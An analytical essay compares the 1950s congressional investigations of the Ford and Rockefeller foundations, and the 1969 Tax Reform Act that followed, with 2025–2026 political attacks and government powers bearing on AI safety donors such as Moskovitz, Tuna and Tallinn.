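Wayne Hays objected to the witness list, among other things. He thought the staff had written a report loaded against the foundations and then found witnesses to support it. His interruptions made the hearings stormy, and Reece's sympathisers have partly blamed them for the committee's failure. One account, quoted in SourceWatch's *Tax-exempt foundations*, blames both Hays's "disruptive antics" and the accusations of McCarthyism. Reece had some reason to be annoyed, but Hays was the main person in the room testing the critics' claims, and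 the foundations had not yet had their turn.

Pendleton Herring, president of the Social Science Research Council, was the first witness to defend the foundations, and the Reece committee stopped his testimony partway through. After eight weeks, the committee's three Republicans outvoted its two Democrats to end the public hearings and take sworn written statements instead. According to Time's *Report Card*, the official reason was to speed up the inquiry and develop the facts "in an orderly and impartial manner". Reece argued that the change helped the foundations because they could make their best case without the embarrassment of cross-examination.

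A written statement does let a foundation avoid awkward questions, but relying on written statements was a loss for the committee as well. Dodd had criticised the Cox inquiry for not putting trustees and officers under oath. The Reece committee got sworn statements, then gave up the chance to question the people who had made them. It also left the testimony of the foundations' critics in the public record with very little spoken reply.

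### The foundations' answers

Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller submitted statements. H. Rowan Gaither, Ford's president, denied that the foundation had used any of its money for subversion, political purposes, propaganda or attempts to influence legislation. Whether this was true depended on the meaning of "political". Dodd's definition included support for attitudes that would normally lead to legislation. By that definition, a study of unsafe housing might be political, and few foundations interested in social problems could have said that they funded nothing political.

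Dean Rusk, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, gave a good and more direct answer to Dodd's claim that foundations caused the "revolution". As Time's *We Pay Our Way* reported, he pointed out that Dodd's argument ignored the Depression and two world wars, each of which had increased the government's powers. Some New Deal measures had also survived changes of party control. Rusk thought many of the allegations were really complaints about the government and the voters who chose it.

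Rusk also rejected the idea that the foundation had neglected pro-American work, noting that its 35 years of fighting yellow fever had benefited Americans as well as people elsewhere. He argued that the relation between empirical research and general principles was an old intellectual question that neither a foundation nor Congress should try to settle. His reply is less convincing for foundations than for Congress, because a foundation that funds one kind of research for decades affects which side of such a question has more professors, even if it never intends to settle the question.

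### A report with two full supporters

The House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations (1954) published its 432-page report in December, less than three weeks after the Senate condemned McCarthy. The majority conceded that, with a few exceptions such as the Institute of Pacific Relations, foundations had not directly supported organisations that helped communism, which was close to the Cox committee's view. Reece had opened the inquiry by promising "the story of how Communism and socialism are financed", as Time later recalled, but the report mostly dropped the part about communism.

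The majority still accused some of the larger foundations of subversion, which it now defined as undermining "vitally protective concepts and principles". On that basis, it held that the foundations had financed the promotion of socialism and collectivist ideas. In May, Dodd had defined subversion much more narrowly, as attempts to change the principles or form of the government by unconstitutional means. The New Deal could not have met that definition, since Dodd agreed that voters had consented to it. The Cox committee had used nearly the same definition as Dodd. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two committees therefore comes from the new definition rather than new facts about the foundations.

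According to *Foundations in U.S* (1954), an account in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the report also argued that the foundations had enormous power over American thinking, that interlocking boards increased this power, and that professional administrators were the ones who used it. The report considered this concentrated power a danger to democratic government even in good hands. It also criticised three newspapers that had attacked the inquiry, the broadcaster Edward Murrow and Senator Paul Douglas. These criticisms made the report easier to dismiss as part of a quarrel.

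Some of the Reece committee's proposals did not depend on any theory of subversion. The majority wanted to limit the life of many foundations to between 10 and 25 years, and to deny tax exemption to any that held more than 5% to 10% of a company's capital or securities. The second proposal addressed family control of companies, which the Cox committee had left to others. A third would have barred foundations from using their money to support socialism, collectivism or any other form of society at odds with American principles, which would have required an official to decide which books and studies the ban covered.

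Hays and Pfost refused to sign. In their minority report, they called the committee's procedures "barbaric" and accused its staff of deliberately ignoring the foundations' written statements. They also revealed that Wormser had at first proposed that the staff study the subject on its own, without public hearings or testimony from interested parties. That would have given the foundations even less chance to correct mistakes, though it might have avoided the spectacle of the hearings.

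Goodwin signed the report, but wrote under his name that he had strong reservations and dissented from many of the findings. In a later statement he rejected its main points and agreed with the Cox committee. So only two of the five members, Reece and Wolcott, fully supported the report's conclusions. Goodwin's view deserves some weight because he was a Republican and, apart from Reece, the only person to sit on both committees.

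### Wormser's defence and Hutchins's attack

Wormser defended the inquiry in a 1958 book, *Foundations: Their Power and Influence*. In the introduction, partly reprinted by Philanthropy Daily, he wrote that the committee's main contribution was to expose foundations that had promoted political ends disguised as charity or education. He thought their managers, perhaps more than their trustees, favoured these ends, and that such activity endangered foundations as an institution. He also credited the hearings with making the foundations re-examine their methods.

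This is a better case than the one Reece took to the House. It requires showing only that tax-exempt money paid for some political projects, not that there was a conspiracy. It also gives people who value foundations a reason to care, since a charity that campaigns may lose the public trust its exemption depends on. Anyone could check each case by comparing the grant's purpose with what the recipient did. Wormser's wider claim, that some foundations' activities had "heavily damaged our society", is much harder to check. Christianity Today (1958) quoted it with approval in an editorial that also objected to the $1,755,000 the Rockefeller Foundation had spent on research into sex. Many readers of Kinsey would have disagreed with the editors about whether that money was wasted, and grant records could not settle the question.

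SourceWatch credits the committee with showing that the large foundations favoured empirical research, team projects, big universities over small colleges, and an international outlook. The committee was probably right on several of these points. Dodd's survey suggested that the grants had gone to a small number of institutions, and the Rockefeller Foundation spent about a third of its grant money abroad. The foundations had preferences and funded work that fitted them, as they mostly admitted.

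Hutchins gave the best-known reply on 26 January 1955, at the National Press Club in Washington, with Reece in the audience. He was not a neutral judge, because he ran the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties group that the Ford Foundation had created and largely paid for, and witnesses had attacked his ideas. In the speech, as quoted by Philanthropy Daily, he called the investigation "a fraud" and said that nobody in their right mind could suppose the trustees of great fortunes were trying to overthrow the country's institutions. He answered the charge that the foundations were an intellectual cartel by saying that the committee had forced them to huddle together, and that one more investigation might turn them into a cartel.

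Hutchins's ridicule works against the idea of a deliberate plot, but much less against the complaint about power, because well-meaning trustees can still decide which subjects get studied. He was more persuasive on definitions and free speech. He said the committee had given old words new meanings and then used them to accuse the foundations. He also asked why Congress, if it could condemn a foundation for empiricism, couldn't condemn a college for empiricism, Presbyterianism or Catholicism. A government that withdraws tax exemptions over ideas can punish any group whose ideas it dislikes.

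He accepted that Congress could investigate foundations and make general rules for them. It could ask whether a foundation was really a tax dodge, a public relations device or a way to serve the donor's personal interests, but he thought a court should decide. Wormser's complaint about disguised politics partly fits these limits. Both men believed that a tax exemption carried obligations, and they disagreed mostly about who should judge whether a foundation had met them.

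### What the evidence supported

Both committees accepted that communists had received foundation grants, and the evidence for this was good, although the cases were few. The charge that foundations had favoured certain kinds of scholarship was also sound. Proving a directed plan to change American education would require different evidence, such as letters in which foundation officers agreed on what schools should teach, minutes of a meeting that set political aims, or grants that depended on a scholar reaching a particular conclusion. Dodd had the foundations' cooperation and six months to look for such documents, but his report quotes none.

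The claim that a few foundations had too much influence over research was more plausible than the claim of a plot, but neither committee tested it properly. The Cox committee said it did not know enough to judge. The Reece majority asserted the claim, but Dodd's report did not establish how much of the research councils' money came from foundations, or what happened to scholars whose work the foundations disliked. Among the nearly 1,000 colleges that had answered the staff, investigators could have compared the courses, appointments and publications of the few that received grants with those of similar colleges that did not, before and after the money arrived.

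## What the investigations led to, and what government can do to a funder now

The Reece committee's proposals did not become law in the 1950s, and the large foundations kept their tax exemption. Congress did not rewrite the rules for foundations until 1969, after a separate inquiry that was mostly about tax and business. In the meantime, the two 1950s committees may have changed what foundations were willing to fund.

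### Kinsey, social science and the library

In 1954, the year of Reece's hearings, the Rockefeller Foundation stopped paying for Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. Its money had reached Kinsey through a committee of the National Research Council, which gave him $1,600 in 1941 and $40,000 a year by 1947, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Funding a Sexual Revolution*. Norman Dodd had singled out this research for criticism in his report to the Reece committee, according to Bryn Mawr College's *The Dodd Report*.

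The foundation was already considering reducing Kinsey's funding in 1948, well before either congressional committee existed, although the timing makes Congress look responsible for ending it. Kinsey's first book had become a bestseller that year, and its royalties were much larger than the grant. Alan Gregg, who ran the foundation's medical division and was Kinsey's main supporter there, suggested a gradual reduction. Kinsey replied with thirteen arguments, the first being that the public would take a withdrawal as a vote of no confidence. In May 1949 the board agreed to three more years of funding, on condition that the royalties also went into the research. That agreement would have run out in 1952, so the foundation apparently kept paying for about two years while Congress was investigating.

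By 1954 Gregg had become a vice-president, and responsibility for the grant had passed to Warren Weaver, who strongly opposed it. Kinsey had also rejected advice to use smaller samples, which came from statisticians the foundation had sent. The archive's account gives several reasons for the break, including Weaver's opposition, the royalties and weariness with a controversy that Congress had made worse.

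The royalties cannot be the whole explanation, because Kinsey still needed new funding and, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Kinsey's Funding*, had not found any when he died two years later. The hearings probably helped people at the foundation who already wanted to stop funding him. There is good evidence that Congress was one cause among several. To show that it was the deciding one, a historian would need something like minutes from 1954 in which the trustees gave the hearings as their reason.

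The broader claim, that the committees made foundations cautious about social science in general, has weaker support. René Wormser thought the hearings had made foundations re-examine their methods, but he had been the Reece committee's lawyer. The Ford Foundation closed its behavioural sciences programme in 1957, which fits the claim, but foundations close programmes for many reasons.

Ford's other behaviour fits the claim less well. Around the end of the Cox inquiry, it gave $15 million to endow the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties group that Robert Hutchins later ran. Reece then cited the Fund as a reason for a second inquiry, according to the Princeton University Library. The first investigation had evidently not frightened Ford away from controversial subjects. A proper test of the claim would compare the applications that foundations rejected before 1952 with those they rejected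 after 1954, since caution mostly consists of not making grants.

In 1956 the Carnegie Corporation and other foundations set up the Foundation Library Center in New York, where the public could look up foundations' reports and other records. This was close to what the committees had asked for. The Cox committee had recommended public accounting, and Carnegie's chairman, Russell Leffingwell, had told it that foundations should have "glass pockets". No law required the library, and it was also useful to scholars and people looking for grants. The committees probably helped bring it about, but the evidence is mainly the order of events and what foundation leaders had told Congress.

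### Wright Patman and the Ford grants

Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, began investigating foundations in 1961 as the only member of a subcommittee. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he studied their tax returns and financial statements and produced more than 5,000 pages of reports. He paid little attention to whether the foundations were too liberal or too conservative.

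Patman argued that great fortunes were moving into tax-exempt foundations, leaving ordinary families to pay more of the country's taxes. He also found foundations that did no real charity and existed to benefit the families behind them. He went too far in blaming foundations for the 1962 fall in the stock market, and a 1965 Treasury report found that they did not have the excessive influence over the economy that he had alleged. It cleared most foundations of wrongdoing but confirmed that some donors were using them for private gain and that others were piling up money in them while giving little away.

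The Treasury proposed a ban on dealings between foundations and their insiders, a minimum level of giving and a limit on how much of a company a foundation could own. These proposals made no progress until budget deficits made tax reform urgent. The Treasury then disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no tax in 1967. The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, opened hearings in 1969 and spent the first week on foundations.

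The Ford Foundation's grants made it an easy target. It had awarded more than $130,000 in travel and study grants to eight former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy, who was assassinated in 1968. The grants looked like political favours, and Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, struggled to defend them. Ford had also helped to pay for a 1967 voter registration drive in Cleveland that many people believed had won Carl Stokes the mayor's office. Two other foundations turned out to have paid Supreme Court justices.

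John D. Rockefeller 3rd probably made things worse by telling the committee that he had given away enough to owe no tax but had chosen to pay some anyway. Members asked why rich people should be able to decide which public benefits to fund instead of paying taxes. That objection applies even if the money is well spent, and critics of Moskovitz and Tuna make it today.

The Ford grants affected the mood in Congress and explain some of the political rules in the final law, but they explain the financial rules less well, because the Treasury had proposed most of those four years earlier. The Senate Finance Committee also discussed ending foundations' tax exemption after 40 years, a milder version of Reece's idea of limiting their life. That proposal failed, and President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969.

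### What the 1969 Act requires today

The Act separated private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or family, from public charities, which have broader support. Congress has changed many details since, but the main rules still apply.

| Rule | What it requires now | Effect on a funder such as the Good Ventures Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on investment income | 1.39% of net investment income | A small cost, which Congress could raise |
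| Minimum payout | About 5% of investment assets each year | It has to spend, but can choose the cause |
| Self-dealing | No loans, sales or most other transactions with major donors, managers and their families, and few payments to government officials | Moskovitz and Tuna cannot borrow from it or sell it property, even at a fair price |
| Company holdings | The foundation and its insiders together may generally own up to 20% of a company's voting shares | A stake of at most 0.8% in Anthropic is far below the limit |
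| Lobbying and elections | A 20% tax on forbidden spending, which the foundation must also try to recover | It can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, but cannot earmark the grant for lobbying |
| Oversight of grants | Advance approval from the tax authorities for the way it selects individuals, and detailed follow-up of grants to most organisations that are not public charities | It cannot simply pick people and pay for their travel or study |

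The rules in the last two rows respond quite directly to the Ford controversies. A foundation can now earmark money for voter registration only if the work is nonpartisan and covers at least five states, so it could not pay for a drive in Cleveland alone. The rule on individual grants does not apply when a foundation supports an independent charity, such as the Horizon Institute, that chooses its own fellows, because the foundation is not selecting the individuals.

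These rules are also stricter for private foundations than for other donors. Individual donor-advised fund accounts have no minimum payout, and a private foundation can meet its own minimum by moving money into one. Checking whether a particular grant was legal therefore requires knowing which legal entity paid it.

Congress can use the tax on foundations' investment income against large funders without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the rate to 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets, but the Senate removed the increase before the bill became law. A foundation that size with $500 million of investment income pays about $7 million now and would have paid $50 million under the House bill. Good Ventures, which reported $10.1 billion in assets, would have been subject to the 10% rate.

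### Audits, revocation and subpoenas

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit a foundation or any of its grantees. It may close the case without changes, demand tax and penalties, or begin to revoke the organisation's tax exemption. By August 2026, nonprofits were worried enough about this that the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law published a guide to preparing for an investigation (Marquez 2026, *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*).

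An organisation that loses its tax exemption generally has to pay the 21% corporate tax, and its donors can no longer deduct their gifts. For the foundation with $500 million of investment income, the tax could be roughly $105 million a year. A grantee that spends nearly everything it receives would owe little tax, so losing donors would hurt it more. Revocation can take years, and the organisation can challenge it in court.

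The IRS needs a legal reason to revoke a charity's tax exemption. Campaigning for a candidate, enriching insiders or pursuing illegal aims can be enough, but holding views the government dislikes is not. The Bull Moose Project accused the donors around Anthropic of pursuing "a regulatory agenda aimed squarely at the Trump administration". Even if true, the accusation would not justify revocation, because charities may study and criticise government policy and do a limited amount of lobbying.

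Congressional committees can ask for documents, issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath, but they cannot tax a foundation or revoke its tax exemption. If a target refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt. The main burdens on a funder may be the legal work and the publication of private emails, which it faces even if the committee finds no wrongdoing.

Section 7217 of the tax code limits the political use of audits by making it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

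The protection has several gaps. It restricts the president, the vice-president, their staff and most of the cabinet, but not the attorney general or members of Congress. The treasury secretary may request an audit in writing if the request follows from a change in tax policy. Officials might also avoid naming anyone by telling the IRS to examine a category of organisations, even if they know whom it includes. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute any violation.

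### How officials used these powers in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), directing federal agencies, including the IRS, to investigate the funding of domestic terrorism and political violence. On 4 December Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, ordered law enforcement to identify the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and investigate tax crimes.

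Governments have good reason to trace money that pays for violence. But in a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock object that these documents treat opinions as warning signs. They cite "anti-capitalism", "anti-Christianity" and views on race, migration and gender. Nothing on their list concerns AI, so an official who wanted to use the memorandum against an AI safety donor would have to connect the donor to violence or to one of the listed views.

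The senators were responding to a New York Post report of 27 August 2026, *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey, 2026). It said that people close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a plan that could end the tax exemptions of left-leaning nonprofits. It named George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The Post estimated that without their exemptions the three would have owed about $165 million in tax for 2024, and that the Soros network would have owed all but about $1 million of that.

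The report relied on unnamed sources and described a plan still being prepared. According to the senators' letter, it also said that officials hoped to finish much of the work before the November midterms. Officials pursuing a serious tax case would have no reason to follow an election timetable, so that detail, if true, would be strong evidence of a political motive. Wyden and Warnock asked Bessent and the head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, for the plan, the names of the officials behind it, and information about any contacts that section 7217 might forbid.

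Bisignano had already told senators that Trump's statements about political opponents had "no influence" on the IRS. Doggett and Sewell (2026), two Democratic members of the House, reminded him in a letter that he had also promised the Ways and Means Committee "100 percent" that the IRS would not open audits or revoke exemptions for political reasons. They complained that he had not answered an earlier letter from April. Protect Democracy, a left-leaning legal group, had sued the Treasury and the IRS earlier in the year.

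This worry extends beyond Democrats. Doggett and Sewell cited criticism of the plan from the libertarian Cato Institute. In 2013, Republicans accused the IRS of political bias in its handling of conservative groups' applications for tax exemption, and the Senate Finance Committee spent two years investigating.

The government can also do a lot of damage before the IRS decides anything. *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (Simani 2026, ProPublica) reports that after the Justice Department charged the Southern Poverty Law Center with fraud, several managers of donor-advised funds stopped their clients from giving to it without waiting for a conviction. A former lawyer for Vanguard Charitable, one of the largest managers, said that managers make such decisions to protect their own reputations.

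### The inquiry into Neville Singham's network

The Ways and Means Committee's investigation of Neville Roy Singham is probably the best recent guide to what an investigation of an AI safety donor would involve. Singham is an American-born technology entrepreneur who lives in China and funds left-wing groups in the United States. In July 2026 the committee subpoenaed the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental. King (2026) reported in *House panel subpoenas three far-left nonprofits as part of probe* that the committee was tracing $39 million from Singham to the three groups and wanted to know whether the money had passed through shell companies.

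The committee had first asked the groups to provide documents voluntarily. Its chairman, Jason Smith, complained that they had not supplied a "single responsive document". The subpoena to the People's Forum demanded information about the group's donors and grant recipients, its dealings with foreign entities and its communications with Singham (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). Smith said the records would help show how the Chinese Communist Party might have exploited American charities. The group's director, Manolo De Los Santos, called the subpoena an attack on the free speech of Trump's opponents.

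The groups then accused the committee of McCarthyism, Fox News reported in August in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (Dorgan, 2026). In October, three months after the subpoenas, three nonprofits linked to Singham still faced a deadline to hand over records, and investigators were threatening to question 21 people under oath (WBAP's *Chinese Communist Party-Linked Nonprofits Took Millions In Donations. Now Congress Wants Answers*, 2026). So the committee's targets had spent those months defending themselves.

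The committee has some good reasons to investigate. If a foreign government directed the money, American law may have required the groups to disclose it, and only records they control could show whether a government did so. But the demand for names of donors and grant recipients covers people who may have had nothing to do with China.

Like the network Kevin Bass described in September, Singham's uses a technology founder's money to support friendly nonprofits, partly through donor-advised funds. But the committee's case against Singham depends heavily on the link to China, and Moskovitz and Tuna, Americans who give mostly through American charities, have no comparable link. Other AI safety donors are more exposed to questions about foreign money. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is Estonian, although Estonia is an American ally.

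The Ways and Means Committee has also tried to use the IRS's powers instead of its own. In September it urged the agency to revoke the tax exemption of the Middle East Children's Alliance over alleged ties to a Palestinian group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation (Mizell (2026), in *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance*). A committee can make this request in public, whereas a cabinet secretary who asked the IRS to audit a named charity could be committing a crime.

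### Has any of this reached AI safety funders?

By early December 2026, no audit, subpoena or revocation aimed at an AI safety funder had become public. There had been calls for an investigation, including Bass's request to Congress, and much hostile rhetoric. In the statements Forlini collected in September, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism but did not announce any legal steps.

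Senator Ted Cruz came closest to making a formal demand to the donors in 2024, when he sent written questions to RAND and several federal agencies. His party was then in the minority, so he could not issue subpoenas on his own. He became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, which made a formal demand much easier, but there is no public sign that he made one to the donors. The government acted against Anthropic in February 2026, but over military use of its models.

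Several requests for investigations involved AI and nonprofit money. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to look into foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centres, though he accepted that people had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (IANS, *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign*, 2026). In September House Republicans asked Bessent and the IRS to examine nonprofit funding behind opposition to data centres, which they linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Smith, *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push*, 2026).

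These requests concern a different movement. People who oppose a data centre often care about its electricity and water use and may have no view on loss of control over AI. In July, the Office of Rep. Lance Gooden (2026) published a letter to the Justice Department that could apply more widely. It is a request to investigate "foreign-linked" advocacy groups and nonprofits that break disclosure laws while taking part in debates about AI. ControlAI, the British campaign group, is foreign-linked in the ordinary sense, but an investigator would still need evidence that it had broken a disclosure law. The letter's more specific questions are about money connected to adversarial governments.

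The lack of public cases does not rule out a private investigation. Tax law forbids the IRS to reveal whom it is auditing, and a foundation under audit has little reason to announce it. Committees can also begin inquiries with letters that neither side publishes. A subpoena or revocation would be harder to keep quiet, so the public record is better evidence that no AI safety funder had lost its tax exemption than that none was under examination.

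The November elections have changed who can issue some of the subpoenas. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who employed a Horizon fellow in 2023, is due to take over the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026), from his office, also lists large technology companies among his targets. This makes a subcommittee inquiry into AI safety donors less likely, but the Treasury, the Justice Department and the IRS keep their powers and remain under the Trump administration.

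## How far the comparison with the 1950s holds

In the 1950s, critics accused a few rich foundations of paying to change what Americans believed. AI safety's donors now face much the same accusation. Someone trying to predict what will happen to them might reason from the earlier case like this:

1. The attacks on AI safety's donors share important features with the attacks on the foundations.
2. In the 1950s those features led to certain effects. The foundations had to answer long inquiries, may have avoided some controversial grants and became more open, but they kept their tax exemptions.
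3. AI safety's donors should therefore expect similar effects.

No one seems to have published this argument about AI safety, so it is mainly original and untested by critics. The closest published comparison is NonZero's newsletter article *AI and the New McCarthyism*, which discusses industry accusations that critics of AI serve China, not that they depend on rich donors. Levine's *McCarthyism has returned to the United States* (2026) compares the Trump administration's pressure on progressive nonprofits with the red scare. After the 2020 election, Philanthropy Daily drew a parallel with Reece's time for large donors in general and suggested that Congress might need another Reece.

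| | Foundations, 1952–54 | AI safety donors, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Ford and Rockefeller held about 31% of the larger foundations' endowments | One grantmaker directs about 71% of the money on the fullest map of the field |
| Charge | Paying for communism, and later for socialism | Manufacturing fear of AI, buying influence, protecting Anthropic |
| Method of proof | Links between foundations, research councils and schools | Links between donors, nonprofits, officials and Anthropic |
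| Who brought it | Two House committees and their staff | Journalists, commentators, industry-linked groups, a few members of Congress, the administration |
| Powers used | Questionnaires, hearings, sworn statements | Letters and public statements, with no known subpoena or audit of a funder |
| Defence | Denial of any political purpose, a record of good works, freedom of thought | Rules on independence, some disclosure, support from people the donors do not fund |
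| Result | One committee largely cleared the foundations, the other condemned them, and no law followed until 1969 | No official finding, and no sign that the public worries less about AI |

### The same kind of accusation

A few large donors make an easy target because their names are easy to remember, which was true of Ford and Rockefeller and is true of Moskovitz. But the evidence is much easier to collect now. The Cox committee could not get the presidential order it needed to read tax returns, so it had to rely on questionnaires and interviews. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Kevin Bass worked from websites and public records. One person with an internet connection can now put together an accusation that once required a vote of the House, though readers can also check it more easily.

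In both periods, critics argued that an idea could not have spread so far without money. Reece said that the influence he opposed could not have gone so deep "had it not been heavily financed", according to EncycloSearch, an online copy of encyclopedia articles. David Sacks made the same inference when he blamed "propaganda money" for distrust of AI. Both men left out another obvious cause, the Depression in Reece's case and the fear of losing jobs in Sacks's.

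Links between people and organisations are poor evidence of a shared plan because they can connect opponents as well as allies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent years at George Soros's investment firm and became its chief investment officer, according to a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Yet people close to Bessent were reportedly planning action against Soros's foundations. NonZero lists the investor Joe Lonsdale among the backers of Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, meanwhile, has supported the Horizon Institute. If that fund is connected to Joe Lonsdale, a chart of donors would link Horizon to one of the AI safety movement's main opponents.

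Today's critics have some better documents than Norman Dodd had. The Future of Life Institute gave a grant partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about AI, and Dodd quoted nothing so direct in his report on the foundations. That grant is evidence of coordination between particular groups, so the weakness of Reece's claim about a network doesn't justify dismissing every such claim.

Critics in both periods also described experts as an unelected class. The Reece committee, as quoted by SourceWatch, found that foundations had affected foreign policy by "supplying executives and advisors to government" and by controlling research with their money. This closely resembles the complaint about Horizon's fellows. Sankar went further in September 2026 and called effective altruists a "Leninist vanguard", meaning a small group that claims special knowledge of the future and a right to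 make everyone else obey.

The Leninist comparison mostly fails, because AI safety groups usually ask elected legislators to pass laws, and the legislators can refuse. A Horizon fellow in the Senate also works for someone voters can remove. The complaint is stronger against RAND's part in President Biden's executive order, since Congress never voted on the order and few people knew who had helped draft it. But the same complaint applies to any outside adviser who drafts rules in private, including one from a technology company.

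### Younger donors with a stake in AI

The foundations of the 1950s could defend themselves with a long record of popular work. The House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations praised their campaigns against hookworm and yellow fever, and considered their work in medicine and public health too well known to need listing. It also credited them with greatly improving American medical schools, though it thought fewer people understood this. AI safety donors have a harder time showing results, because they aim to prevent something that has not happened. Moskovitz and Tuna can cite the malaria programmes they fund, a defence that METR and Epoch AI don't have.

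Ford and Rockefeller were also far larger than most foundations of their time, whereas Coefficient Giving does not stand out in this way today. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the EA Forum, the Gates Foundation grants roughly 8.5 times as much each year. The large foundations of the 1950s funded many fields, from medicine to the arts, which gave many universities and researchers a reason to defend them against attacks from Congress. AI safety is one small field, and few people outside it would lose money if the grants stopped.

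Today's donors also differ from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations in their ties to one movement. The foundations' trustees came from similar backgrounds, but they did not belong to a movement with a name, conferences and published doctrines. Effective altruism has all three, which makes it more plausible that its members coordinate. Opponents can also ridicule the movement's beliefs on unrelated subjects, as Sankar did with the welfare of shrimp. Some people have an incentive to deny belonging to it. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. Critics can treat such a denial as concealment even if it is true.

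The most important difference is the donors' investment in Anthropic, which strengthens the case of today's critics. Robert Hutchins, the foundations' best-known defender, accepted that the government could ask whether a foundation was really a scheme to promote its donor's personal interests. The closest concern in the 1950s was that families used foundations to keep control of their companies, which was a question about tax and ownership. The concern now is that grantees assess a company in which their donors invested, which directly affects whether readers can trust the research.

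Jaan Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which get most of their money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna, account for about 78% of the funding on Weiss-Blatt's map. Some of that money came from other donors, and an early investment does not show what someone owns today or how a grantee behaves. But critics of the 1950s foundations could not point to a conflict of interest on this scale.

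AI safety's supporters are also much more open about politics. Ford's president denied that the foundation had spent anything on political purposes or attempts to influence legislation. Groups such as ControlAI could not say that, because their purpose is to change the law. Philanthropy Daily noted that Hutchins had defended foundations' right to hold unpopular views but not political activity itself, and said that a modern Hutchins would probably have to defend that too.

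René Wormser's warning that political activity endangers foundations applies to donors who fund both research and campaigns, since the campaigns can make the research look partisan. But Wormser mainly objected to disguised politics, and a group that openly asks for a law does not fit that description. Since 1969 the law has also set fairly detailed limits on what foundations may pay for, so a critic can check whether a particular grant broke them without deciding whether AI safety is political.

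### Critics with more to gain and fewer rules

Reece's critics thought he was after political advantage, but no business stood to make money if the Rockefeller Foundation lost its reputation. AI companies could gain a good deal if AI safety groups were discredited. Some companies would face less regulation, and Anthropic's competitors would benefit if buyers and officials came to see its warnings as a sales technique. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summed up the accusation as a claim that safety talk was one company's commercial tactic.

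A competitor joined the criticism in the same week. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately questioned the motives of AI safety groups and suggested that some served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. It isn't improper to ask who funds these groups just because OpenAI had an interest in the answer, since almost anyone who asks who pays for research has one too.

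There is now some evidence of paid attacks. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money for more than a year to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose any payment. One disclosure named Build American AI, which Leading the Future backs. This is better evidence of organisation than the timing of the September posts, but it does not show that anyone paid for the attacks on METR or Jacob Coxon.

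Congressional rules gave the Reece committee's targets protections that people attacked on social media lack. Wayne Hays could interrupt witnesses, demand that the foundations get a hearing and publish a dissent, and the hearing record let later readers see how weak some of the testimony was. Someone who posts an attack on X doesn't have to publish a reply. But the committee's targets also had more to fear because, unlike someone posting on X, the committee could compel them to answer.

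The executive branch did not open the foundations' tax returns to the Cox committee in the 1950s, but in 2026 the administration was itself among the critics, and it controls the tax authorities and the prosecutors. *Inside Job* (Mintz 2026), a paper published by the MacArthur Foundation, describes how the administration and its allies in Congress, Republican states and private business used many tactics against philanthropies in 2025. Its examples include racial justice, climate change and voting rights, but not AI. The government could therefore do more to AI safety's donors than Reece could do to the Ford Foundation, but there is no public sign that it has started.

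### Does the comparison flatter AI safety?

Comparing today's critics with a 1950s committee can make them sound like McCarthyites. That would be convenient for AI safety groups, because few people feel obliged to answer accusations they see as a witch-hunt. Almost anyone under investigation can allege McCarthyism. The nonprofits linked to Neville Singham accused a House committee of it, although the committee had a legitimate reason to ask whether a foreign government was directing their money.

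The label also exaggerates what has happened. Levine notes that President Truman's loyalty programme screened five million federal workers, of whom 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Nobody has reported anything similar in AI safety. Even NonZero, which treats the comparison with McCarthyism as useful, concedes that the industry advocate it criticises has not tried to get anyone fired for their beliefs and that Hollywood-style blacklists are unlikely.

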